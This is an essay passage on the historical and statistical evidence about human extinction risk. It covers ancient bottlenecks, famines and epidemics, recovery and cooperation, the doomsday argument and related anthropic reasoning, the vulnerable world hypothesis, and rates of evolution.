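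People in south-east Arabia, however, may have died out. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia between 60,000 and 16,000 years ago* (2026) reports a gap in the archaeological record from about 80,000 to 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it. Toba is one suggested cause, but the gap lasts 20,000 years and may have started before the eruption, so a long dry period could explain it just as well.

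The eruption may also have been less sudden than researchers assumed. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* (2023) interprets layers in a seafloor core taken near the volcano as evidence that the main phase consisted of about six eruptions over roughly 10,000 years. If so, each may have released less sulphur than a single giant eruption would have. The evidence as a whole makes a worldwide near-extinction after Toba unlikely, but it comes from a handful of places and doesn't show how many people died.

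### Repeated downturns in the last 30,000 years

Smaller population declines were common. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied 154 of them in 16 regions, including the Near East, the Korean Peninsula, the Caribbean, Norway, arid Australia and the Yukon. They roughly estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, assuming that more people leave more charcoal, bone and other datable remains. For each region they fitted a curve of steady growth, then looked for periods when the number of dates fell significantly below it.

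The typical downturn lasted about a century, but 29 lasted more than 500 years. Activity fell by more than half in only about a third of them. Judging by the median recovery score, a region had regained about 78 percent of the lost activity by the end of a downturn, although activity was still below its starting level at the end of 86 percent of downturns. Another downturn often interrupted the recovery.

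Riris and colleagues' main finding is that populations that had downturns more often had shallower ones and recovered better. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than several other groups, which may have made them more vulnerable but also more practised at recovering. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors passed on useful knowledge about their surroundings, but call this speculation.

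Part of the link between frequency and resistance may come from how they measured frequency. They divided a downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length. The fourth downturn in a region would score 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 8 if it lasted 500. So brief downturns get higher frequency scores, and they are probably also shallower.

Radiocarbon dates also cannot show who recovered. If everyone in a valley died and strangers moved in a century later, the number of dates would fall and rise much as it would if the original families had rebuilt. The study also left out published cases without a downturn, so it compares only populations that suffered some losses. It does show that people repeatedly survived in or returned to very different regions after declines that would have seemed disastrous to those living through them.

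### Many habitats, and the groups that did not survive

Humans probably persisted partly because they had learned to live almost anywhere. Ben Arous and colleagues (2025) dated stone tools from Ivory Coast to about 150,000 years ago, when the site was wet tropical forest. Hallett and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, combined dated African sites with reconstructions of the ancient climate. They found that from about 70,000 years ago people used difficult habitats, from dense forests to deserts, much more. Later migrants also settled high plateaus and the Arctic.

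A wide geographic range protects a species because most disasters don't hit every habitat equally hard. A drought that empties a desert may leave a rainforest or a coast habitable, and people from there can resettle the desert later. Suppose a species has ten separate populations, and each has an even chance of dying out in a bad century. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If a single cause affects them all in the same way, the chance could be as high as 1 in 2.

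A wide range did not save humanity's relatives, however. The Denisovans, a sister group of the Neanderthals, lived in both Siberia and Tibet, but they survive only as traces in the DNA of some living people. Local groups of *Homo sapiens* disappeared too. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers of Greenland, who turned to seafood when their crops were at risk. This protected them in the short term but left them more exposed as the North Atlantic cooled, and by about 1500 their settlements were empty.

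Most of the people in these studies could also feed and clothe themselves without distant suppliers. A group of foragers that lost contact with its neighbours still knew which plants were edible and how to make its own tools. Most survivors of an industrial collapse would lack such skills, so the foragers' survival is weak evidence that people today would survive a collapse. A wide geographic range offers the least protection against dangers that travel with people, such as the European diseases that reached Native Americans.

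## How people hold up under famine, plague and isolation

Archaeologists can show that people stayed in a valley through a bad century, but they can rarely tell how hungry those people were or how they treated one another. Experiments and written history provide better evidence on both.

### Starvation in one body

Late in the Second World War, the physiologist Ancel Keys began starving 36 volunteers at the University of Minnesota. According to *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005), they were conscientious objectors, and the study aimed to learn what hunger does and how to feed starved civilians back to health. *Modeling transitions in body composition* (Hargrove, Heinz and Heinz, 2008) reanalysed the data on 32 of the men. They ate normally for 12 weeks, at about 3,500 kilocalories a day by the end. For the next 24 weeks they got about 1,570 kilocalories a day from two meals,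 mostly of cereal, bread, potatoes, turnips and cabbage, and still had to walk 22 miles a week. Their average weight fell from 69.4 kg to 52.6 kg, a loss of 24 percent.

Their bodies adapted by using less energy. At rest they burned about 1,600 kilocalories a day before the experiment and 1,000 at the end. A smaller body needs less energy, but *BIOSPHERE2 Energy metabolism* (2018) reports a fall of 16 percent even per kilogram of metabolically active tissue. Weight loss slowed so much that Hargrove and colleagues project a plateau just under 50 kg. The men were therefore close to burning only as much energy as their rations supplied, but they were far weaker. Their average score on a fitness test dropped from 64 to 18.

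Keys, Brozek and colleagues (1945), in *Experimental Starvation in Man*, reported that the men grew silent, irritable and depressed, lost interest in sex and complained of feeling old. They could still reason clearly in discussion, but they neglected their studies and chores, and their social life "dwindled to almost zero". Some also became reckless, and *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* mentions spending sprees, violent impulses and risks that endangered the men themselves. These symptoms went away once the men ate properly again. According to *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function*, their depression scores also returned to normal.

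Army doctors who had just seen starving people in the Netherlands and German concentration camps thought the Minnesota men looked strikingly similar. But the volunteers were healthy young men with doctors, a warm building and a known end date. Even in July most of them wore heavy clothes, and Keys and colleagues thought any lack of heating would have made them suffer bitterly. The researchers had also chosen a weight loss near what they considered the safe limit for six months. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* points out that some camp inmates and prisoners of war had lived on 400 to 800 kilocalories a day or less, and that starvation had gone on for years. The experiment is good evidence that people can recover from severe hunger, but it doesn't show how many would die in a famine.

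### Deaths and births in real famines

Famine reduces births as well as killing people. Ó Gráda, Li and Lumey (2023), in *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, collected figures for five famines, including the German siege of Leningrad, where at least 700,000 people died. The city recorded 79,411 births in 1939 and 12,987 in 1942. In October 1942, some nine months after the worst hunger, it recorded 62 births, about 1 percent of the monthly average in 1939. Evacuation and the departure of men for the front also contributed to the fall. In the Dutch famine of 1944–45, which killed about 20,000 people, births nine months later were 46 percent below the previous year's level.

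Births usually recover quickly when food returns. China's famine of 1959–61 killed roughly 30 million people, and the birth rate fell from 35 to 20 per 1,000. At 1961 rates, a woman would have had about three children by age 40, compared with between five and six before the famine and, at 1963 rates, almost seven. Our World in Data's *Do famines curb population growth?* (2018) estimates that the famine killed 2 to 5 percent of the population and prevented a similar number of births, yet had almost no long-run effect on China's population.

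The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about a million people and drove another million abroad. Instead of recovering, the island's population kept falling, and by 1911 it was only about half what it had been in 1841. Our World in Data attributes most of the later decline to causes other than the famine, chiefly emigration in search of better prospects. Births still exceeded deaths, by the widest margin in the districts that the famine had hit hardest.

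A population can make up for a few years of lost births because most women who go without a child during a famine are still young enough to have one afterwards. That would not hold if the famine lasted for decades. If births had stayed at Leningrad's lowest level for 30 years, the city would have had almost nobody young enough to have children, even if every adult had found enough to eat.

### The worst epidemics

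The influenza of 1918 reached most of the world and killed 1 to 5 percent of its people, according to the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. The world's population was growing by roughly 1 percent a year in the 1920s, fast enough to replace such a loss within a few years. Earlier epidemics killed much larger shares of the people in smaller areas, especially where nobody had met the disease before. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, list several such outbreaks:

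| Place and date | Disease | Estimated share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Athens, 430 BCE | Smallpox (disputed) | 25 percent |
| Japan, 735 | Smallpox | 30 percent |
| Europe, 1347–51 (the Black Death) | Bubonic plague | 30–50 percent |
| Mexico, 1520 | Smallpox | 30–50 percent |
| Mexico, 1545–48 | Cocoliztli, a fever of uncertain cause | 80 percent |
| Inca empire, 1585–91 | Smallpox and measles | 30–60 percent |
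| Iceland, 1707–09 | Smallpox | 20–25 percent |
| North-western United States, 1830–40 | Malaria | 87 percent |

In the Americas such outbreaks followed one another for more than a century. Koch and colleagues calculate from 119 published regional estimates that about 60.5 million people lived there in 1492. By 1600 the population had fallen by about 90 percent (likely range 87 to 92 percent), to about 6 million. People who survived influenza might die of smallpox, and those who survived both might die of measles. If eight new diseases each kill 30 percent of the people still alive, about 6 percent of the original population is left.

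The 90 percent fall in the Native American population took place over four or five generations, at about 2 percent a year, and reflects births that never happened as well as deaths. Disease was only part of the cause. Colonists killed, enslaved and displaced people, and when most of a village fell ill at once, nobody was left to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. Koch and colleagues find no evidence that Native Americans' low genetic diversity made the diseases deadlier.

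The exact loss is uncertain because nobody counted the population before the epidemics. One estimate for the Caribbean is a 99 percent loss by 1570, from 4 million people to 22,000. The 4 million comes from the friar Bartolomé de las Casas. Most modern estimates put the starting population at 300,000 to 500,000, which would make the loss 93 to 96 percent. For the Americas as a whole, estimates of the decline go as low as 31 percent. Such low figures are hard to reconcile with better-studied regions, such as central Mexico and the Inca heartland, where the loss also seems to have been around 90 percent.

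The World's *European contact* puts the deaths in the Americas at 10 percent of the world's population and calls this the largest loss of life in history as a share of humanity. The Black Death may have killed as large a share. If Europe had roughly 80 million of the world's roughly 400 million people, the plague killed 6 to 10 percent of humanity in Europe alone, and it also devastated the Middle East and North Africa. About nine-tenths of humanity survived each catastrophe.

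### How long recovery took

England lost perhaps half its people to the Black Death and did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century, partly because the plague kept returning. Its institutions recovered much faster. The government cancelled the Parliament due in 1349, but Parliament met again in 1351 and passed a law to hold down wages, because the surviving labourers could now demand more. By 1356 the English were winning battles in France again. A state could evidently lose a large share of its subjects and still collect taxes, hold courts and wage war.

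Native American states did not recover, because the Spanish conquered the Aztec and Inca empires while the epidemics were spreading. According to estimates that Koch and colleagues cite, the Indigenous population kept falling until about 1650 in central Mexico, more than a century after the conquest, and until the 1930s in North America. Repeated shocks and a hostile power probably explain much of the contrast with Europe, where survivors of the plague kept their land, rulers and laws.

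### Panic and cooperation

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began interviewing disaster survivors in the early 1950s and concluded that panic is rare. He defined panic as headlong flight in which people lose self-control and ignore everyone else. It tends to occur when people think they can still escape but the way out is closing and nobody will help them. Far more often, survivors look for their relatives, dig out their neighbours and share what they have.

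Later research on crowds supports this view. In 1979, 11 people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati, and newspapers blamed a selfish stampede. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied witnesses' statements to the police and found that most people had tried to help those around them and stopped only when the pressure of the crowd made it impossible.

Shipwrecks provide some of the best evidence that people in danger often put themselves first. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, men stood back and women were far more likely to survive. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) examined 18 wrecks and found that this was unusual, since in general women survived less often than men, and crew more often than passengers. Plague has also turned people against each other. In 1349 the citizens of Strasbourg burned hundreds of Jews, whom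 rumour blamed for the disease. But in 1666 the villagers of Eyam, in England, agreed to isolate themselves so that the plague would not spread, and about 260 of them died.

Most research on cooperation concerns sudden, local emergencies that last hours or days. Long hunger is a harder test because sharing food may mean watching one's own children starve. In the World Peace Foundation's *Guilt, shame, and maternal agency*, a woman recalls that during the 1988 famine in what is now South Sudan, some of her neighbours starved while their closest relatives still had cows. Some of those relatives later left the area because they could not bear the shame. They evidently still believed that they should have shared, but that belief had not been enough to save their starving relatives.

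A breakdown in cooperation kills people, but it doesn't necessarily make extinction more likely. Families who keep their cows to themselves may survive a famine that would have killed everyone if they had shared equally. Cooperation matters more for tasks that no household can manage alone, such as keeping a quarantine or guarding seed grain until the next planting.

### Crews cut off by the polar winter

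Nobody can reach winter crews in Antarctica for months, a degree of isolation that most disaster victims don't face. At the American South Pole station, this lasts from about February to October. Many people there sleep badly, lose concentration and irritate each other, but few become seriously ill. When the anthropologist Lawrence Palinkas and his colleagues assessed 313 people who had wintered at two American stations in the 1990s, about 5 percent met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder.

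These crews are volunteers who have passed medical checks, with heat, stored food and a date for going home. Some earlier expeditions ran out of supplies. In 1881 Adolphus Greely took a party of 25 to Ellesmere Island, in the Canadian Arctic. With plenty of food, all of them lived through two winters. Two relief ships, sent in successive summers, failed to reach them, and they moved south to a camp with rations for only a few weeks. During the third winter the men began to starve, and Greely had one of them shot for stealing food. Seven were alive when rescuers arrived, and one of those soon died.

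John Franklin's expedition set out for the Arctic in 1845, and all 129 men died. Inuit families living in the same region at the time had learned to survive the cold. The sailors lacked their clothing, hunting skills and knowledge of the ice, and depended on what they had brought.

Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, from 1991 to 1993. They tried to do without outside supplies and grow all their own food. They lost a lot of weight and split into two hostile groups, but they kept working together. When the oxygen fell to dangerous levels, the managers pumped in more.

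### When nobody can help

The main objection to using this history as evidence about extinction is that most of these people could get help from outside or had somewhere to go. Trucks brought food to Leningrad across the ice of Lake Ladoga and carried out hundreds of thousands of people. According to *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*, the Dutch famine ended when the German surrender let relief through. Irish families boarded ships to America. A worldwide disaster could leave nobody to send food and nowhere better to go.

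Flight may be less important than the Irish case implies. Migration Information Source's *The Emerging Crisis* finds no definitive answer to whether famines generally cause mass migration. Flight can also worsen an epidemic. Koch and colleagues think people moving along trade routes, and to places far from the Europeans, helped spread disease in the Americas. Staying isolated can be safer. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and the territory had no deaths from influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

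Ukraine in 1932–33 is a better test, because the Soviet government both caused the famine and blocked escape, forcing migrants back to their villages early in 1933. Ó Gráda and colleagues estimate that 3.6 million people died, about one in eight of the population, and note that nine-tenths of the deaths came between March and August 1933. Grain consumption around Kiev then doubled in August and September, after the harvest. Most Ukrainians survived without relief from abroad, but they had to hold out only until that harvest. A disaster that ruined several harvests in a row, as some models of nuclear war predict, would be much harder to survive.

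The Americas after 1492 are the strongest reply to the objection. Outsiders brought the diseases, and many of these outsiders made the survivors' lives worse. The losses continued for generations, but about 6 million people were still alive across two continents in 1600. No recorded famine or epidemic has come close to killing everyone over so wide an area. Today's population of eight billion would have to fall by 90 percent seven times in a row to drop below a thousand.

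Smaller peoples have disappeared, however. European settlers cut the Beothuk of Newfoundland off from the coast where they fished. Hunger, tuberculosis and violence reduced their numbers, and the last known Beothuk, Shanawdithit, died in 1829. There were probably never more than a few thousand Beothuk, so they could withstand far smaller losses than the peoples of Mexico or Peru.

The reply is strongest for natural disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. An infection also tends to spread less easily as its potential hosts become fewer and more scattered. Living far from other people does not by itself protect against worldwide crop failure.

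## Arguments from our place in history

Some physicists and philosophers have used only our place in human history to try to estimate how long humanity will last. These estimates don't draw on evidence about particular dangers, such as how people have coped with famines and plagues.

### Gott's rule

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe it, you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. There is then a 95 percent chance that you are in the middle 95 percent, with at least 1/40 of the lifetime behind you and at least 1/40 still to come. If exactly 1/40 has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past. If exactly 1/40 remains, it will be 1/39 as long. So,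 with 95 percent probability,

past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39.

For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. By the same reasoning, the chance that humanity will end within a century is 100 ÷ 200,100, or about 0.05 percent, because it will end that soon only if less than that fraction of its lifetime remains. The chance that it will end by 2100 is about 1 in 2,700.

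Gott (2007) reports several tests of the rule in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. Of the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his original paper came out, 40 had since closed, all within the predicted limits. The rule was also right for 295 of the 312 world leaders whose cases were settled, or almost 95 percent. But the limits are very wide. For Elizabeth II, the rule predicted between one and 1,611 more years on the throne.

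A rule that works across a mixed collection can still fail badly for one member. For a month-old baby, Gott's rule gives a 97.5 percent chance of death before the age of about three and a half. The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concluded that the rule contains "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power Gott claims. Gott would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. He also accepts that records of similar cases give better predictions, but points out that nobody has such records for other intelligent species.

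Gott's rule uses only humanity's age, but we also know roughly how long other mammal species last and that people have recently built nuclear weapons. The rule would give the same 0.05 percent if nobody had ever built one, so the figure is no reason to worry less about them.

### Counting births instead of years

In his 1993 paper, Gott asks readers to think of themselves as random intelligent observers. This suits counting people better than counting years, because some centuries contain more observers than others. In *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, the Population Reference Bureau (PRB) estimates that about 117 billion people have been born. At some 130 million births a year, the next century would add 13 billion, or 10 percent of all births by then (13 ÷ (117 + 13)).

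| | Counting years | Counting births |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 200,000 years | 117 billion births |
| 95 percent range for the future | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 3 billion to 4.6 trillion births, or 23 to 35,000 years |
| Even chance of ending within | 200,000 years | 900 years |
| Chance of ending within a century | 0.05 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance of ending by 2100 | 0.04 percent | 8 percent |

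The answers differ so much because the population has grown. The past hundred years are a two-thousandth of the species' history but contain roughly a tenth of its births.

The number of births is uncertain. No population data exist for more than 99 percent of human existence, and PRB thinks its method may undercount births. If the true number were twice as high, the risk for the next century would fall to about 5 percent. With 60 billion births, a figure common in the older literature, it would be 18 percent.

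A forecast measured in births also limits the number of future people, not how long humanity lasts. If the population shrank until there were a million births a year, another 117 billion births would take 117,000 years.

People in earlier times could have made the same calculation. On PRB's figures, there had been about 55 billion births by the year 1. Someone who knew this would have given humanity an even chance of ending before the next 55 billion, but humanity passed that mark in the late 1960s. The method allows for some people to live early in a long history, so this doesn't refute it. But it does mean that a 10 percent risk per century reflects nothing unusual about the present except its high number of births.

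### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a related argument that starts from what you already believe about the future. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) explains it using two possibilities. Either humanity dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion births in total, or it lasts much longer and reaches 200 trillion.

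The argument relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, which is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from everyone who will ever live. Your birth rank is your place in the order of all human births, somewhere around 117 billionth. If the total is 200 billion, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion. If the total is 200 trillion, it is 1 in 200 trillion, a thousand times smaller. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter future by 1,000. Suppose you began by giving that future a 1 percent chance. Its probability is now

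(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would rise to 50 percent. Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30 percent, partly because of this argument, which Bostrom calls controversial.

At present birth rates, even the shorter future in this example would last about 640 years before humanity reached a total of 200 billion births. To see what the argument implies about 2100, we need a third possibility, an end in that year after about 127 billion births. Suppose we initially give this a 1 percent chance, the 200 billion total 9 percent and the 200 trillion total 90 percent. Dividing each probability by the corresponding number of births, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent, gives about 15 percent, 84 percent and 1 percent. The argument almost eliminates the very long future, but most of the probability moves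 to an end several centuries away.

With a suitably vague prior, the doomsday argument gives the same answers as Gott's rule applied to births. Gott illustrates this with a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unknown town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams there are. If the prior probability of each total is proportional to one divided by that total, there is a 50 percent chance of at least 200 trams and a 10 percent chance of at least 1,000. Someone with good evidence about the town's size should base the prior on that evidence instead, as should someone with good evidence about the dangers facing humanity.

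### Who belongs in the sample

It isn't obvious why the doomsday argument should compare us with all members of *Homo sapiens* and nobody else. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal points out that changing this group, the *reference class*, could easily change the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten. If descendants with computers implanted in their brains don't belong to it, the argument might not count against their settling the galaxy. They could be numerous even if very few ordinary humans are still to be born. The argument is therefore as compatible with humanity's transformation as with its extinction.

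In a stranger example from Olum, God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you should be 99 percent sure the coin landed heads, because otherwise you would probably have been a chimpanzee. If they don't, the chance of heads is 50 percent. The answer depends on the mental abilities of chimpanzees, even though you already know you aren't one.

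*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument by comparing birth rank with latitude. Its author was born at about 56 degrees north, and could estimate the population of any group from the number of its members born further south. A larger group would give a larger estimate, but the estimates would not contradict each other, because they concern different groups. The group has to be chosen fairly, though, because anyone who defines theirs by a recent historical landmark will naturally be near its beginning.

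Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. You can apply the argument to *Homo sapiens*, the genus *Homo* or all mammals, and in each case it multiplies the probability of a total N by 1/N. Your birth rank is higher in a broader class, so the forecast for that class is more optimistic. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. It also means that a forecast for a class that includes posthumans or intelligent machines gives little information about when *Homo sapiens* will end.

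### Whether existing is evidence of a long future

Another reply starts from the fact that you exist at all. If 200 trillion people will ever live, there are a thousand times as many chances for you to be one of them as there are with 200 billion. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you should favour the larger total by that factor of 1,000. This cancels the factor of 1,000 by which your birth rank favours the smaller total, so the probability of the short future stays at your original 1 percent. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first discussed this idea, and Olum defends it.

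To decide between the two assumptions, Olum imagines an experimenter who tosses a coin and fills ten rooms if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. In one version she draws people at random from a large pool, so being chosen at all is evidence for tails. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then brings the chance of heads back to 50 percent. In the other version she has guaranteed you a place, so being chosen isn't evidence for either result, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99 percent likely. Olum thinks birth is like the first version because nobody was guaranteed a place in the world.

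Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can test the theories, a philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Olum accepts this conclusion if the theories started out equally likely, but suggests that a theory may be less likely the larger the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković then change the example so that both universes are the same size but one is more crowded. The philosopher bets on the more crowded universe, loses when the experiment supports the other, and confidently makes the same bet again.

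The doomsday argument has equally odd consequences. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) calls it a presumptuous philosopher problem in the opposite direction, since it also produces great confidence about things nobody has observed. Olum describes a case of Bostrom's in which a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, which would do great damage without killing everyone. Humanity resolves to settle space, which would vastly increase its numbers, only if the star explodes. The doomsday argument implies that this plan makes the explosion unlikely, even if any explosion would already have happened and its light would not yet have reached us.

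Neal rejects the argument without adopting the self-indication assumption as a separate principle. He proposes that you treat everything you know, including your most trivial memories, as evidence that somebody with exactly those memories exists. Your birth rank then rules out any total number of humans smaller than itself but does not favour a small total over a large one. Brewer and colleagues object that this method can lead you to conclude, merely because you exist, that life is common in the universe. In their example, someone who starts with very little idea how often life arises becomes 99.9 percent sure that it arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

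Neal also runs the argument backwards. The last human alive, knowing that nobody came after her, should conclude that few people came before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this, but reply that any statistical method can mislead someone with very unusual data. In practice, the last human would also have ruins and libraries as evidence of a large past population.

Bostrom and Ćirković reject the self-indication assumption but still find the doomsday argument inconclusive, because they think people may reasonably use different reference classes. That seems right, but the argument can still affect the estimates of people who doubt it. In the three-possibility example, someone who gave equal weight to the self-sampling answer of 15 percent and the self-indication answer of 1 percent would put the chance of humanity ending by 2100 at 8 percent. Anyone confident in self-indication would stay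 at 1 percent, and would need evidence about actual dangers to justify that figure.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Other arguments give reasons to expect more danger now than in the past. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

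His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Nearly everyone would refuse, but if even one person in a hundred million did it, a world of eight billion people would have 80 bombers.

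Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

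Easy bombs are only one way the world could be vulnerable. A technology might reward whichever country attacked first, or encourage millions of people to do small amounts of damage that added up to a disaster. Scientists might also destroy civilisation by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

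Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. Both are far short of extinction. In the worst version of his scenario, the bombings stop once society is too damaged for anyone to assemble a bomb, and the survivors may eventually rebuild. Some black balls could kill everyone, such as a bomb that ignited the atmosphere, but most of his examples are better arguments for expecting collapse than extinction. The hypothesis also includes no date.

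Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims there is such a trend, but it matters less to the hypothesis, since a single discovery could make mass destruction easy without one.

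### Will the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. He thought those that survive it become much safer. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, also thinks humanity could outgrow the danger.

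If the risk really is one in six per century, it must have risen recently, because humanity has survived for so long. How long humanity can expect to last depends on whether the risk falls again. The table treats every catastrophe as extinction and uses one in six only as an example.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | Average number of further centuries survived |
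|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 forever | 83 percent | 16 percent | 1 in 83 million | 5 |
| 1 in 6 for 2 centuries, then 1 in 1,000 | 83 percent | 69 percent | 63 percent | 695 |
| 1 in 6 for 10 centuries, then 1 in 1,000 | 83 percent | 16 percent | 15 percent | 166 |

The value of reducing this century's risk depends on whether the danger will later pass, though the risk this century is the same either way. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that if the risk stays constant, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only a tenth of a century of human life, however high the risk is. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then 0.1 percent, the same reduction is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, it is again worth only about a tenth of a century. People who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing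 it is enormously valuable therefore also have to believe that the danger will be brief.

Thorstad argues that they have not given enough reason to expect this. The present is supposedly so dangerous because of new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. He examines three reasons the risk might nevertheless fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains in enough detail how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity between countries, for example, would give governments more reason to protect everyone, but he doubts that this would be enough. Several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so a world government's constituency would be at most 20 times larger than theirs.

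Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, when the main worries are about technologies such as engineered disease and artificial intelligence. Safety research can also create risks, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. And each country has an incentive to let others pay to protect the world.

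Space settlements would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a small colony on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligent machine, or from people determined to spread a disease there. Settlements around distant stars might be safe, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

Thorstad argues only that the fall in risk lacks support, which doesn't show that it won't happen. He also sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage the risks. Under Bostrom's hypothesis, a vulnerability closes if people develop an affordable defence or lose the ability to do the damage. Otherwise, the world remains vulnerable permanently.

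## How fast biology could be changed, by evolution and by technology

How soon humanity could end by transformation depends partly on how fast living things change and how long one species takes to become two. Biologists have measured both, and at those rates evolution could barely alter humanity by 2100. Reproductive technology could change individual children much faster, but the rest of the population would still be alive.

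### Rates of evolution

Biologists often measure the rate of evolution in *haldanes*. As *Evolutionary Footprint* explains, one haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation in a trait's average. The standard deviation describes how widely individuals differ, and for adult height within one sex it is about 6.7 cm. An older unit, the *darwin*, measures proportional change over a million years.

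Evolution can be quick over a few generations. *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution* compared plants grown from seeds of the same invasive species collected in 1994 and 2005. The traits that had changed evolved at 0.01 to 0.13 haldanes, mostly between 0.04 and 0.08. At 0.06 haldanes and 25 years per generation, average human height would change by about 1.2 cm by 2100. If height had changed at that rate in one direction since farming began 10,000 years ago, it would have changed by 1.6 metres.

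Fast changes seldom add up like this. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* reports that vertebrate body size changes rapidly over a handful of generations, then relatively slowly for more than a million years, with large bursts only over longer periods. One reason is that selection often reverses. When a drought hit a Galápagos island in 1977, finches with large beaks survived best because they could crack the hard seeds that remained. After heavy rain in 1983, small seeds became plentiful and finches with smaller beaks did better. Selection also tends to hold a trait near a value that works. Before modern medicine, for example, very small and very large babies died more often than babies of medium weight.

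A mammal species usually takes about two million years to split into two, which is roughly 80,000 human generations. Horses and donkeys separated about four million years ago and can still produce mules, although mules are almost always sterile. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* interbred after their lineages had been separate for roughly half a million years.

It can happen much faster. House mice that reached Madeira on ships within the past thousand years or so have formed several groups with different numbers of chromosomes, because some chromosomes fused. Hybrids between these groups tend to be less fertile. But mice can breed several times a year, so even this took thousands of generations.

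### Where one species ends and another begins

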